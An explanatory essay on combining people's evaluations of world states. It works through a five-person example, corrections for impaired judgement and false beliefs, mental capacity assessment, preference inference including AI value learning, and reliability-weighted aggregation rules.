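# Aggregating people's evaluations of world states: impaired judgement, changed minds and the choice of averaging rule

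## What is aggregated, and the three corrections

A world state is a description of how things might be, complete enough for someone to judge how good it would be. Evaluating a world state means making that judgement and expressing it as a score or a place in a ranking. People who evaluate the same states seldom agree, so anyone who has to act for all of them needs a way to combine their evaluations into one ranking. Social choice theory studies such procedures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* includes votes, preferences, judgements and welfare among the possible inputs, and a rule that makes sense for one of these can be a mistake for another.

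Welfare economists need such rankings to judge whether a policy makes a society better off. *The Possibility of Social Choice* (Sen, 1999) traces the history of the two methods they inherited. Borda and Condorcet, French mathematicians of the 1780s, worked from voters' rankings. Their contemporary Jeremy Bentham added up utilities, which required comparing one person's gain with another's loss. In the 1930s Lionel Robbins and others persuaded economists that nobody could make such comparisons scientifically. Economists then relied instead on rankings and the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, the aggregate must do the same.

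Health agencies have a narrower need. To compare a treatment for blindness with one for chronic pain, they have to put a value on living with each condition. Some writers want an AI system to learn what people value and to serve it. Some of them mean the existing practice of training language models on people's preferences between answers, while others mean something as ambitious as coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe the pursuit of aggregate preferences as part of the dominant approach in that field, and they reject it. They would have people negotiate separate standards for the many roles that AI systems fill. This still leaves open whose judgements count in setting the standards, which they also discuss.

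### Five evaluators and three states

Suppose five people score three world states, X, Y and Z, from 0 (worst) to 10 (best).

| Evaluator | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Ben | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| Chen | 2 | 9 | 5 |
| Dita | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Eli | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| **Mean** | **4.6** | **7.0** | **5.2** |

Y ranks first on the raw means by a comfortable margin. The Pareto principle alone leaves the three states unranked, because for every pair of states at least one of the five people disagrees with the others.

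Two of the answers are suspect. Dita had a high fever when she gave hers. When well, she would say 6, 2, 5, which reverses her ranking. Chen holds a false factual belief that bears on the three states, and with that belief corrected would say 6, 7, 5. Chen would still put Y first, but only one point above X instead of seven. These facts are given in the example. The organisers of a real survey would have only the scores in the table. They would have to discover the fever and the false belief, then estimate what Dita and Chen would have said without them.

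### Scores, choices and satisfaction

The numbers in the table are stated evaluations. Economists have more often preferred to work from choices, on the theory that what people pick reveals what they prefer. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, much of machine learning took over this idea in a softened form that allows for slips. The usual model, Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of a choice $c$ grow exponentially with its expected utility:

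$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

Here $U$ is the person's utility and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person chooses the better option. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows the person gets closer to always choosing the best one.

Choices alone cannot reveal a person's values in this way, because different utilities can produce the same choices. With two options, the odds of choosing one over the other depend only on $\beta$ multiplied by the gap in utility. Suppose Ana takes one option over another 69 times in 100. A utility gap of 8 with $\beta = 0.1$ produces that frequency, and so does a gap of 2 with $\beta = 0.4$. A gap of −8 with $\beta = -0.1$ also produces it, which would mean that Ana prefers the other option but tends to choose the one she likes less. That last hypothesis is absurd, but her choices alone cannot exclude it. Zhi-Xuan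 and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that a bias towards simpler models of the chooser does not exclude it either.

It is also hard to infer evaluations of world states from people's choices, because people choose jobs, food and sometimes governments, but never whole world states. An observer has to extrapolate a long way from such choices. Asking people is more direct, but they do not have ready-made scores to report. On the account that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour, people construct a preference from their reasons and values when they need one. If that is right, a person's condition when asked can affect the answer a good deal.

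Felt satisfaction differs from both choice and evaluation. An addict may keep choosing a drug that gives him little pleasure and that he would rate as a curse if asked. A mother can give a high score to a state in which her children flourish after her death, although she will feel nothing then.

Formal social choice theory leaves out these differences and treats a preference only as an ordering. Gilardone and Baujard (2013), in *Individual judgments and social choice in Sen's idea of justice and democracy*, point out that the theorist may read that ordering as choice, desire, utility or fulfilment without changing the proofs. They reserve the word "judgement" for an opinion that someone has formed by careful reasoning. A person giving an evaluation is trying to make a judgement in this sense, but may not have reasoned carefully, as Dita's fever shows.

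### Good for oneself and good overall

When Eli gives Y a 7, he might mean that his own life would go fairly well in Y, or that Y is fairly good all things considered, counting everybody's lives, fairness and whatever else he thinks matters. These are answers to different questions, and an aggregate that mixes them has no clear meaning.

The most common mistake is to count people twice. Suppose Ana gives X 10 points, 6 for how well she would do and 4 for her pleasure at how well Ben would do, and Ben also gives X 10. Adding their scores to measure total welfare counts Ben's good twice, once through his own score and once through Ana's. People with many friends then get more weight than people with none. If Ana and Ben are instead each estimating how good X is overall, no one is counted twice, and it makes sense to average their scores because they are judging the same thing.

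So whoever writes the question has to decide which kind of answer to ask for, and they often don't. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise applied alignment work for conflating judgements under one particular norm, such as whether an answer is harmful, with people's all-things-considered preferences. They add that a sum of elicited preferences may track neither welfare nor value. Gilardone and Baujard report that Sen made a similar objection in economics in 1977. He opposed using one general framework for every exercise in social choice, and thought the standard one, Kenneth Arrow's, was inadequate for aggregating interests.

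### Evidence and claims

Most disputes about correcting and averaging scores stem from disagreement about why a score should count. One view is that an evaluation is evidence, an estimate of some fact about value that all the evaluators are trying to get right. Another is that it is a claim, which expresses what its holder has at stake and should count whether or not it is accurate.

Voting theorists have long known both replies. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012) describes them. Either voters' preferences are idiosyncratic and voting is a way to find a compromise, or some candidates really are better and each vote is a noisy perception of which. The paper traces the second view to Condorcet, who supposed that each voter ranks any two candidates correctly with some probability above one half.

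Taking votes as evidence allows a precise procedure. The analyst writes down a noise model, which gives the probability of every possible vote for each possible right answer, and then looks for the right answer that would make the actual votes most probable. Statisticians call the result the maximum likelihood estimate. Conitzer and Sandholm asked which familiar voting rules work out to be such estimates, and found that every rule that awards points by rank does. Their proof for the case of a single winner is short. Let $s_j(w)$ be the points that voter $j$'s ranking gives to option $w$, and suppose that, if $w$ is truly best, the probability of that ranking is proportional to $2^{s_j(w)}$. With independent voters the probabilities multiply:

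$$P(\text{votes} \mid w \text{ is best}) \propto \prod_j 2^{s_j(w)} = 2^{\sum_j s_j(w)}$$

The option with the most points is therefore also the most likely to be best. If a first place in each of the five evaluators' rankings earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a third place none, Y gets 7 points and X and Z get 4 each. Under this noise model, the five rankings are $2^3 = 8$ times as probable if Y is best as if X is best.

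Someone who thinks of votes as claims on the outcome can add up the same points and read the total as the fairest available compromise, without treating it as an estimate of the truth. *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting* (2023) similarly derives a family of approval rules both as ways to maximise voters' utility and as ways to estimate a correct outcome, and proves theorems that link the two derivations.

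The agreement has limits even in the mathematics. When voters are equally reliable and their errors are independent, if the votes of two groups each make the same option the most likely to be the best, the pooled votes must do so too. The single transferable vote, which eliminates the weakest candidate round by round, can violate this condition when the aim is to find a winner, so it cannot be an estimate of the best candidate under any such noise model. Conitzer and Sandholm also show that if voters' errors can depend on one another, a suitable noise model exists for any rule.

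The difference between evidence and claims matters in practice when either of those two conditions, independence or equal reliability, fails. If Ben had no view of his own and took Ana's, his scores would add very little evidence because they would repeat hers, but his claim would be just as strong, provided he still had as much at stake as she did. Dita's fever makes her scores less reliable. If they are evidence, it is natural to discount them or throw them out, as one would the readings of a faulty thermometer. But if they are a claim, throwing them out deprives her of her share in a decision that affects her as much as anyone. Since the fever has garbled her claim, the right response is to find out what it really is.

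*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) makes a closely related distinction between the annotators whom AI companies ask to judge the outputs of language models. Annotators can give a company reasons through what they say, if they serve as evidence, or through who they are, if they have authority. A company looking for evidence about facts should recruit people who know the subject, and may take agreement among them as a good sign. A company that defers to its annotators' authority should draw a random, representative group, and has no reason to expect them to agree. Similarly, Ana and Ben put X first, while the other three evaluators put Y first. If there is a fact about which of X, Y and Z is best, at least two of the five are wrong, but if the scores are claims, none of them has to be.

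Authority in Coyne's sense is narrower than a claim. Dita has a claim simply because she would have to live with the result, but a lone annotator has no authority. Coyne thinks authority requires a representative group, and probably the developer's consent as well. He also describes an arrangement that fits neither evidence nor claims, in which annotators extend the designers' judgement to new cases and the designers may overrule them at will. He does not think that evidence and authority exclude each other. He cites the philosopher David Estlund's comparison with juries, whose verdicts people have reason to accept both because juries track the truth and because their members are chosen at random. That seems right, though juries do not have to decide how to count the judgement of a member impaired by fever.

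A deeper difficulty with treating evaluations as evidence is that there may be no single fact for everyone to estimate. Sen held that the truth of "x is a better state than y" can depend on the position of the person who asserts it. Gilardone and Baujard illustrate this with his example of the moon, whose size relative to the sun looks different from the earth and from space, though neither observer is mistaken. Sen's moral example compares murdering someone with failing to prevent a murder by somebody else. A bystander may see the two resulting states as equally bad, but the person who would be the murderer in one of them has good reason to rank them differently. Anyone in that position would have the same reason, so the difference is not just a matter of taste.

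If Sen is right, some of the disagreement in the table could remain even if everyone had perfect information and perfect health. His idea is less useful for deciding which disagreements to leave uncorrected. He includes being short-sighted, not knowing a language and being unable to count among the conditions that make up a position, and a definition that broad could also cover Dita's fever. Gilardone and Baujard themselves say that the definition risks being trivial or circular.

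### The three corrections

Nobody who knew about the fever would be content with the raw means, and there are three places at which one might correct them.

One correction deals with impaired judgement, meaning any lasting or temporary condition that makes a person's stated evaluation a poor guide to their own values or to the facts. Dita's fever and Chen's false belief are both examples. Possible treatments include exclusion, a reliability weight (a number that makes an evaluation count for less when its source seems less accurate) and repair. Repair replaces the faulty scores with the best estimate of what the same person would say unimpaired, and counts that estimate in full.

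Another correction concerns changed minds. Ana, Ben and Eli are healthy and hold no false belief that anyone has noticed, yet they too might answer differently with more information and a month to think. An idealised evaluation is what a person would say under specified better conditions like these. It is hard to estimate. In addition, some changes of mind correct no mistake by the person's earlier standards, because what the person cares about has changed. Gilardone and Baujard draw from Sen the warning that an outside evaluator may substitute his own favourite notion of a person's good for hers, which applies especially here.

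The remaining correction is to the arithmetic. Dita's scores span ten points and Ben's span four, so a plain mean responds more to Dita's likes and dislikes than to Ben's. The table doesn't show whether she feels more strongly or just uses a wider range of numbers. Normalisation is meant to address this by rescaling each person's scores before adding them. The mean is also only one of several averaging rules, including the median and the minimum, which may put different states first given the same five sets of scores.

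## Telling when an evaluator's judgement is impaired

The scores Dita gave while feverish, 0, 10 and 3, look no stranger than Ana's 10, 2 and 6, so nobody could detect the fever from the table. The organisers would have to interview Dita about her reasons, find out what condition she was in when she answered, or ask her again later. Each method misses some bad judgements and relies on a standard of good judgement that has to come from outside the method.

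### Capacity interviews

Doctors treating a physical illness must respect a refusal from a patient who is capable of deciding, so they need a way to tell who is capable. In England and Wales they apply the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, under which people are unable to make a decision if they cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate their decision. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* call this a "functional" test because it concerns the process of deciding. Clinicians often use a structured interview, the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, which the psychologist Thomas Grisso and the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum developed with colleagues. It covers four abilities: understanding the information, appreciating that it applies to oneself, reasoning with it, and expressing a choice.

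Capacity in this sense is specific to a decision and a time, so a person can have it for one decision and lack it for another. Coventry City Council's guide to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* lists drugs, alcohol, illness and disability among the possible causes of incapacity. Under the Act, the impairment may be temporary, and nobody may infer incapacity merely from someone's age or appearance, or from a condition that invites unjustified assumptions. Dita could therefore lack capacity on Tuesday and regain it by Friday.

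An interviewer could test the four abilities on world states by asking Dita to describe Y in her own words, say what her life would be like in it, and explain why it deserves ten points more than X. If the fever has left her confused, she will probably struggle. Chen would pass easily, because someone can reason well from a false premise and capacity interviews were never meant to detect false beliefs of this kind. The Act would not cover Chen either, since being misinformed is not an illness, a disability or an effect of drink.

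Researchers have measured how well assessors agree, usually with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Cairns, Maddock and colleagues (2005), in *Reliability of mental capacity assessments in psychiatric in-patients*, had two interviewers see the same 55 patients separately, one to seven days apart. The interviewers agreed in 91% of cases. One judged 43.6% of the patients incapable and the other 45.5%, so they would have agreed about 51% of the time by chance, and kappa is 0.82.

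That agreement is high, but the conditions were favourable. The interviewers had the structured tool, a clinical interview and the case notes, and ward staff had already excluded some patients as too disturbed to take part. When Cairns and colleagues compared the interviewers' verdicts with those of the patients' own clinical teams, kappa fell to 0.51. Four senior clinicians who read only transcripts agreed moderately with the interviewer (0.60). Their agreement rose to 0.84 on a later set of transcripts that came with short clinical summaries, though by then they had also had practice. An organiser judging Dita from her written answers has even less information than a transcript would provide.

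Marcó-García, Ariyo and colleagues (2024), in *Decision making capacity for treatment in psychiatric inpatients*, reviewed ten further studies of reliability, and all ten reported agreement of 0.75 or better on at least one measure. In most of them, several assessors rated a single joint interview, which makes agreement easier than holding separate interviews. Agreement within a study is also little help in deciding where to draw the line. In one sample of 215 inpatients that the review covers, 4 people (1.86%) lacked capacity by a very low cut-off on the MacArthur interview, and 75 (34.9%) lacked it by Irish legal criteria. As Owen, Szmukler and colleagues (2013) explain in *Decision-making capacity for treatment in psychiatric and medical in-patients*, the interview has no total score and is not meant to give a pass or fail by itself, so it cannot determine the right cut-off.

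The raters in the London study met to discuss the patients they had disagreed about and found that they differed mainly over how much inconsistency to tolerate. Some thought a few stretches of good reasoning were enough for capacity, while others thought anything beyond a trivial contradiction ruled it out. The raters also thought they had probably been readier to find capacity in patients who agreed to treatment. Okai and colleagues' review, *Mental capacity in psychiatric patients* (2007), found 29 different assessment tools in use and lists refusing treatment among the strongest risk factors for being judged incapable. An illness that destroys insight could cause both the refusal and the incapacity, so the association alone doesn't prove bias. But assessors who favour patients who agree to treatment are partly judging the decision, when they should be judging how the patient reached it.

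### Choices made in suspect conditions

Economists usually have records of what people chose and no interviews. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a way to judge people's welfare from choices that conflict. They describe a choice situation as a pair $(S, d)$, where $S$ is the set of available options and $d$ is an "ancillary condition", a circumstance that may affect the choice but that a planner should not count in judging the options. The order of the options on a page is an example. Let $C(S,d)$ be the options that the person is willing to choose in that situation, and let $G$ be the set of situations whose choices the analyst is willing to take as a guide. Then $x$ is better for the person than $y$, written $x P^* y$, if

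$$y \notin C(S,d) \ \text{ for every } (S,d) \in G \text{ with } x, y \in S$$

An option $x$ beats $y$ if the person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available. This relation cannot form a cycle. If $x$ beat $y$, $y$ beat $z$ and $z$ beat $x$, a person offered all three could not choose any of them, but people do choose something.

However, the relation leaves many pairs unranked. Dita puts Y above Z above X with the fever and X above Z above Y without it. If $G$ includes both conditions, no state is better for her than any other. If the analyst leaves out the fever, her ranking is complete. Chen puts Y first both before and after losing the false belief, but X and Z change places, so with both conditions in $G$ the analyst can say only that Y is better than the other two. The relation also doesn't measure the gaps between states, so it doesn't show how much correcting Chen's belief narrows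 Y's lead.

Adding a situation to $G$ can remove rankings of this kind but never create one. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other relation ranks more pairs without sometimes overruling a choice within $G$. How many pairs stay unranked depends on how much the person's choices vary. Suppose one state offers 4 more units of safety than another but 8 fewer of income, and irrelevant details of the question can move someone's weight on safety, relative to income, anywhere between 1 and 3. The safer state then comes out anywhere from 4 units worse to 4 units better, so the two are unranked. If the weight moves only between 2.5 and 3, the safer state always comes out better.

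To get a fuller ranking, the analyst has to exclude some choices as suspect. Bernheim and Rangel would exclude a choice if the person misperceived the options, through inattention, a lapse of memory, a bad forecast or a failure to learn from experience. They mention American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that the traffic comes from the right. In an earlier paper on addiction, they used neuroscience to argue that cues associated with a drug disrupt the brain's forecasts of reward, so choices made around those cues are a poor guide to the addict's welfare. Chen would pass a capacity interview, but the misperception criterion would exclude Chen's scores, because Chen is in effect scoring states that differ from the ones described.

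They insist on evidence other than the choices themselves. They reject asking Dita which of her answers to trust, because that only produces another answer, given in a condition of its own, which might also need checking. They also reject going by her most frequent answer, since she may think best in a condition that seldom occurs. They don't treat every passing state as a source of error. They count hunger as part of what an option would be like for the person, and allow that moods can be too, so a meal eaten hungry is a different good from the same meal eaten full.

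### Asking again

Surveys offer a cheaper check. Organisers can ask the same question twice, or look for contradictions such as preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Both checks measure noise, and neither measures a steady bias. Write a person's score on occasion $t$ as

$$s_t = v + b + e_t$$

where $v$ is the score that person would give with unimpaired judgement, $b$ a constant bias and $e_t$ random error. The difference between two occasions is $e_1 - e_2$, from which $b$ has vanished. Chen will give much the same scores next month if the false belief is still in place. If Dita's fever lasts a week and the second survey comes on the third day, she may be consistent too. Her feverish ranking contains no contradiction.

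Experiments on anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on a later judgement, show that a person's judgements can be consistent but wrong. Bernheim and Rangel discuss work by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, who found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. As long as the anchor stays the same, a person's choices can satisfy every standard axiom of rational choice. Agreement between assessors does not rule out error either. If two psychiatrists share a bias towards patients who accept treatment, the bias will raise their kappa.

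An evaluator who gives the same world state a different score on a retest may have impaired judgement, but she may instead have learned something or noticed a consideration she had overlooked. The organisers therefore have a reason to ask her why her score changed.

### Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of data on people's behaviour can show which of their answers were mistakes. They consider AI systems that try to learn what people want by watching them. They model a person as a reward function $R$, which represents the person's values, and a "planner" $p$, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality and bias. The observer sees only the behaviour $p(R)$ and tries to infer $R$ from it.

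Eli scored the states 1, 7 and 6, and suppose that when offered all three he picks Y. As with Ana's choices between two options, an absurd explanation fits as well as the natural one:

- His values are 1, 7 and 6, and he picks the highest.
- His values are −1, −7 and −6, and he picks the lowest.

In general, if $-p$ is the planner that does with any values what $p$ would do with their opposites, then $(-p)(-R) = p(R)$, and the two accounts predict the same behaviour in every situation. A third account, in which Eli values nothing and is just built to behave as he does, fits as well. Any values are compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. An AI system that tried to serve Eli without assuming anything about his planner would therefore run a serious risk. Whatever it did, some values compatible with everything it had observed would make the result fall short of the best possible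 by at least half as much as the worst it could have done.

Scientists usually deal with such excess freedom by preferring the simplest hypothesis. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the values. Reversing both in Eli's account adds only two minus signs, so its length hardly changes. The account in which he values nothing is about as short as any account can be. Any full account of his planner and values can generate his behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour, and the account without values needs only that description and a few extra lines. A realistic account would have to record, among much else, how strongly Eli anchors on irrelevant numbers and why he does it more for some goods than others, so Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it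 is longer. Their other results depend on using a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the true account was the shortest.

More surveys would not help, because the argument already assumes that the observer knows all of the person's behaviour, including the evaluations they state. If Eli adds that he really does want Y, the upside-down account predicts that too. The theorem does not cover brain scans, which may well show that a circuit behaves differently in fever, but someone still has to decide that the difference is a malfunction.

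An assumption about the planner or the values, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a "normative assumption", makes the inference possible again. One such assumption is the Boltzmann model with a positive $\beta$. It excludes the upside-down Eli, but using it leads us to mistake steady biases for preferences. Other researchers specify particular biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards, and infer the person's values and the strength of the bias together. Another approach is to learn the planner from examples in which the person's goals are already known. For Dita, it would be enough to assume that her scores express her values when she is well and that the fever distorts her scores. Almost everyone would accept that, but we could not have established it from the scores alone.

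### Where people disagree about what is irrational

Armstrong and Mindermann still hope to find such assumptions. People judge one another's rationality all the time and often agree, and Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation. For example, hardly anyone thinks that a man's real values come out when he is very drunk or, in a case of anchoring, that his social security number should affect what he pays for wine.

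People agree less outside such cases. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite experiments on choices between gambles in which people disagreed about what was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

The tests can give different results for a depressed evaluator. Marcó-García and colleagues found that incapacity was most common in schizophrenia and mania, and that symptoms of depression were associated with better capacity and insight. Most depressed evaluators would probably pass a capacity interview, but someone can understand and compare three world states well while expecting misery in all of them. Whether the low scores are mistaken depends on why they are low. Bernheim and Rangel discuss severe anxiety attacks, which can impair a person's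 decisions and also change how things feel. They would correct the faulty decision-making but keep the abnormal feelings, by estimating what the person would choose if thinking clearly with those same feelings. On that approach, a depressed man's forecast that his own life in Y would be bleak might be accurate if he would still be depressed there, but his forecast that everyone else's life would be bleak too is much more doubtful.

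Anger and grief are harder to classify, because both can be responses to something real. A woman who has just learned that her employer cheated her may score any state in which he prospers harshly. She may be exaggerating, or she may have noticed an injustice that calmer people overlook. A father whose son has died may give a low score to every state without him. The father has not obviously made a mistake, and he would probably be offended if someone offered to correct him.

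There is no such agreement about religious conviction. Suppose Ben's scores depend on his belief that God commands a certain way of life. An atheist organiser would see this as a false belief like Chen's, while a devout organiser would see the atheist evaluators as misinformed. Whoever classifies the belief as an error settles part of the disagreement that the aggregate was supposed to represent.

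People seem to agree most readily that someone's judgement is impaired when that person would later disown the answer, as the drinker does in the morning and Dita does when she recovers. This is a sensible working test, but it assumes the later verdict is better. Bernheim and Rangel consider someone who makes a choice in advance and reverses it at the time. The earlier choice might be wiser because the person isn't yet tempted, or the later one might be wiser because the person then feels what is at stake. We can't tell which from the choices alone. The problem is worse in dementia, where a patient may no longer share the values behind the instructions she left when well.

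### Dissent as illness

Whoever decides what counts as impairment has power over others, and people have abused that power. In 1851 Samuel Cartwright, a physician in Louisiana, proposed a disease called drapetomania to explain why enslaved people ran away. In the Soviet Union, psychiatrists diagnosed political dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia", a supposed form of the illness that developed so slowly that the patient could seem normal. When the authorities arrested General Pyotr Grigorenko in 1969 after years of protest, a panel in Tashkent found him sane. A second panel, at the Serbsky Institute in Moscow, then found him mentally ill, citing his reformist ideas, and the state confined him until 1974. American psychiatrists who examined him in 1979 found no mental illness.

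The danger can also arise without a dictatorship or bad faith. The American Psychiatric Association classed homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973. An organiser in the 1960s who excluded the mentally ill on the best professional advice could have discarded gay people's evaluations, and the experts consulted might have agreed with one another almost perfectly.

Unequal treatment today is harder to establish. Marcó-García and colleagues report research in which clinicians were much less likely to find capacity in Black African and Black Caribbean patients than in White patients. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for substance misuse, self-harm and diagnosis together. That may mean the groups differed in illness and the assessors were fair. But if clinicians had already diagnosed the groups differently for the same symptoms, adjusting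 for diagnosis would hide the bias.

Grounds for suspecting that an evaluator is impaired are much safer when they don't depend on the evaluator's opinions. A nurse can find Dita's fever with a thermometer before anyone has seen her scores, whereas the Serbsky panel had to read Grigorenko's opinions to diagnose him.

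## Excluding, weighting or repairing unreliable evaluations

Once a nurse finds that Dita has a fever, the organisers can exclude her scores, give them half weight, or repair them by changing 0, 10 and 3 to 6, 2 and 5. They can also shrink her scores towards the midpoint of the scale, on the grounds that an unreliable score carries little information. The means below use everyone else's scores as stated, including Chen's.

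| Treatment of Dita's scores | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 4.60 | 7.00 | 5.20 |
| Excluded | 5.75 | 6.25 | 5.75 |
| Half weight | 5.11 | 6.67 | 5.44 |
| Shrunk towards 5, reliability 0.3 | 5.30 | 6.30 | 5.48 |
| Repaired | 5.80 | 5.40 | 5.60 |

Only repair changes the winner. The other four evaluators give Y 25 points and X 23, so Y leads by 2 without Dita. Her feverish scores favour Y by 10, so if she has weight $w$, Y leads by $2 + 10w$. Excluding her or reducing her weight therefore shrinks Y's lead but can't reverse it. Repair replaces her feverish scores with the ones she would have given when well, which favour X by 4 points, so X wins by 2.

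Shrinking looks more like repair, because Dita keeps a full place among the five. It replaces each score $s$ with $5 + r(s - 5)$, where $r$ is her reliability, so with $r = 0.3$ her scores become 3.5, 6.5 and 4.4. But this multiplies the gaps between her scores by 0.3 and adds the same constant to all three, so it ranks the states exactly as a weight of 0.3 would. Shrinking would be a sensible repair if the fever only added random noise. In that case

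$$r = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of unimpaired scores around 5 and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise, and the shrunk score is the best linear guess at the unimpaired one. Dita's fever reversed her ranking, though, and no reliability between 0 and 1 can reverse it back.

Repairing an evaluation requires much more knowledge than excluding or weighting it. Suppose the organisers think there is a probability $q$ that Dita's real scores are 6, 2 and 5, and that otherwise the fever didn't change her scores. Her expected score for Y is then $10 - 14q$ points higher than her expected score for X, and X overtakes Y overall only if $q$ exceeds 6/7, about 86%. If the organisers are less sure than that, they should stay with Y or, better, wait until she recovers and ask her again.

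Exclusion can also change the winner. If the organisers drop Chen as well as Dita, the means for X, Y and Z are 7.0, 5.3 and 6.0. If they instead repair both people's evaluations, the means are 6.6, 5.0 and 5.6. Both methods put X first here by chance, since the result of exclusion depends only on the people who remain.

### What the weights should be

If evaluations are evidence, we can calculate how much each should count, starting from Condorcet's jury theorem. In the theorem, voters choose between two options, and each independently picks the better one with probability $p$. If $p$ is above one half, the majority in an odd-sized group becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. With $p = 0.6$, a majority of five is right about 68% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. If $p$ is below one half, larger groups do worse.

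Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out in 1982 what to do when voters differ in reliability. Let voter $i$ be right with probability $p_i$, and suppose both options start out equally likely to be the better one. Each vote for an option then multiplies the odds in its favour by $p_i/(1-p_i)$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the best rule is a weighted vote with weights

$$w_i = \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

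A vote from someone who is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds that their choice is correct by 9, while a vote from someone who is right 60% of the time multiplies them by 1.5. The stronger voter therefore outweighs five of the weaker ones, who multiply the odds by $1.5^5 \approx 7.6$, but not six, who multiply them by about 11.4. A voter who does no better than a coin flip gets zero weight, and one who does worse gets a negative weight, because the opposite of their vote is more likely to be right. A weight of −0.4 on Dita's feverish scores would put the states in the same order as repairing them, but the organisers could justify that weight only if they knew how the fever had affected her scoring, and then they could repair the scores instead.

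For numerical scores, the corresponding rule weights each evaluator in proportion to $1/\sigma_i^2$, where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of that evaluator's errors. This gives the most precise weighted mean if each score is the true value plus an independent error that averages zero. If fever makes Dita's errors spread three times as widely as everyone else's, she gets a ninth of the weight each of the others gets. The means are then 5.59, 6.35 and 5.68, so Y still wins. The formula allows for errors that scatter in both directions, but Dita's fever pushed Y up and X down.

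*Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi, 2021) shows that exclusion and weighting are closely related. It requires that when two separate groups of evaluators merge, the merged group's result is some weighted average of the two groups' results. If the evaluators' scores are varied enough, every rule that meets this requirement ranks the evaluators and averages the scores of those in the highest rank present, using fixed weights that do not depend on who else is in the group. The rule ignores everyone in a lower rank, so excluding Dita amounts to putting her in one.

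They also prove that the lower ranks disappear if evaluators vary along a continuum and a slight change in an evaluator can change the result only slightly. A rule that discards everyone with a temperature above 39°C violates the second condition, because a tenth of a degree can decide whether a person counts. An organiser can avoid such jumps by reducing a person's weight gradually as their temperature rises. None of this helps with repair, which changes Dita's scores rather than the weight they are given.

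### Estimating reliability without an answer key

All these formulas need to know how reliable each evaluator is. A teacher can find that out by marking a test, but nobody has a list of the correct scores for world states. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene faced the same problem in 1979 with five anaesthetists who had rated 45 patients' fitness for a general anaesthetic. No one knew how fit the patients really were. Dawid and Skene estimated the patients' true fitness and the doctors' error rates together, in steps that apply to any set of questions with a few possible answers:

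1. For each question, take the share of evaluators who gave an answer as the first guess at the probability that it is true.
2. Treat those guesses as correct, and estimate how often evaluator $j$ gives answer $l$ when the truth is $k$. Call this $\pi^{(j)}_{kl}$. Estimate also how common each true answer is, $p_k$.
3. Use these rates to revise the guesses. If evaluator $j$ gave answer $a_{ij}$ to question $i$, the probability that the truth is $k$ is proportional to $p_k \prod_j \pi^{(j)}_{k,a_{ij}}$.
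4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

The more often an evaluator agrees with the emerging consensus, the more influence they have over it. This method can work very well when there is a truth to find and the evaluators make mistakes independently. Even then, the data are equally consistent with the opposite answers being true and nearly everyone being nearly always wrong. The method settles on the version in which the majority is right because it starts from the most popular answers.

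That start is reasonable for anaesthetists but much less so for people with different values. Suppose the organisers ask our five evaluators 100 yes-or-no questions about which of two world states is better. Chen, Dita and Eli share one set of values and always agree. Ana and Ben share another, which gives the same answers to 60 of the questions and the opposite answers to 40. All five are healthy, well informed and careful, and yes and no are equally common in both groups of questions. The first round of the method estimates that Chen, Dita and Eli are right 84% of the time and Ana and Ben 76%. After the second round the estimates are 97% and 63%, and they soon settle at 100% and 60%. The method has therefore treated Ana and Ben's different values as a 40% error rate. Because someone estimated to be always right gets an infinite log-odds weight, Ana and Ben end up with no influence on any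 question where they disagree with the others.

This happens because the method treats every answer as evidence about a common target. It also assumes independent errors, which the organisers can check. If Ana and Ben each made independent mistakes 40% of the time, they would both be wrong on about 16 questions in 100. Here they both depart from the majority on 40. This is good evidence that something other than chance explains their answers. It might be shared values or a shared false belief, and the organisers would have to ask Ana and Ben for their reasons to find out which.

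Shared errors also make a crowd less informative than its size suggests. If the errors in $n$ equally reliable people's scores have pairwise correlation $\rho$, their mean is only as precise as that of $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ people with independent errors. With a correlation of 0.5, the mean of five people's scores is as precise as that of about 1.7 independent people, and adding more people can never make it more precise than the mean of two.

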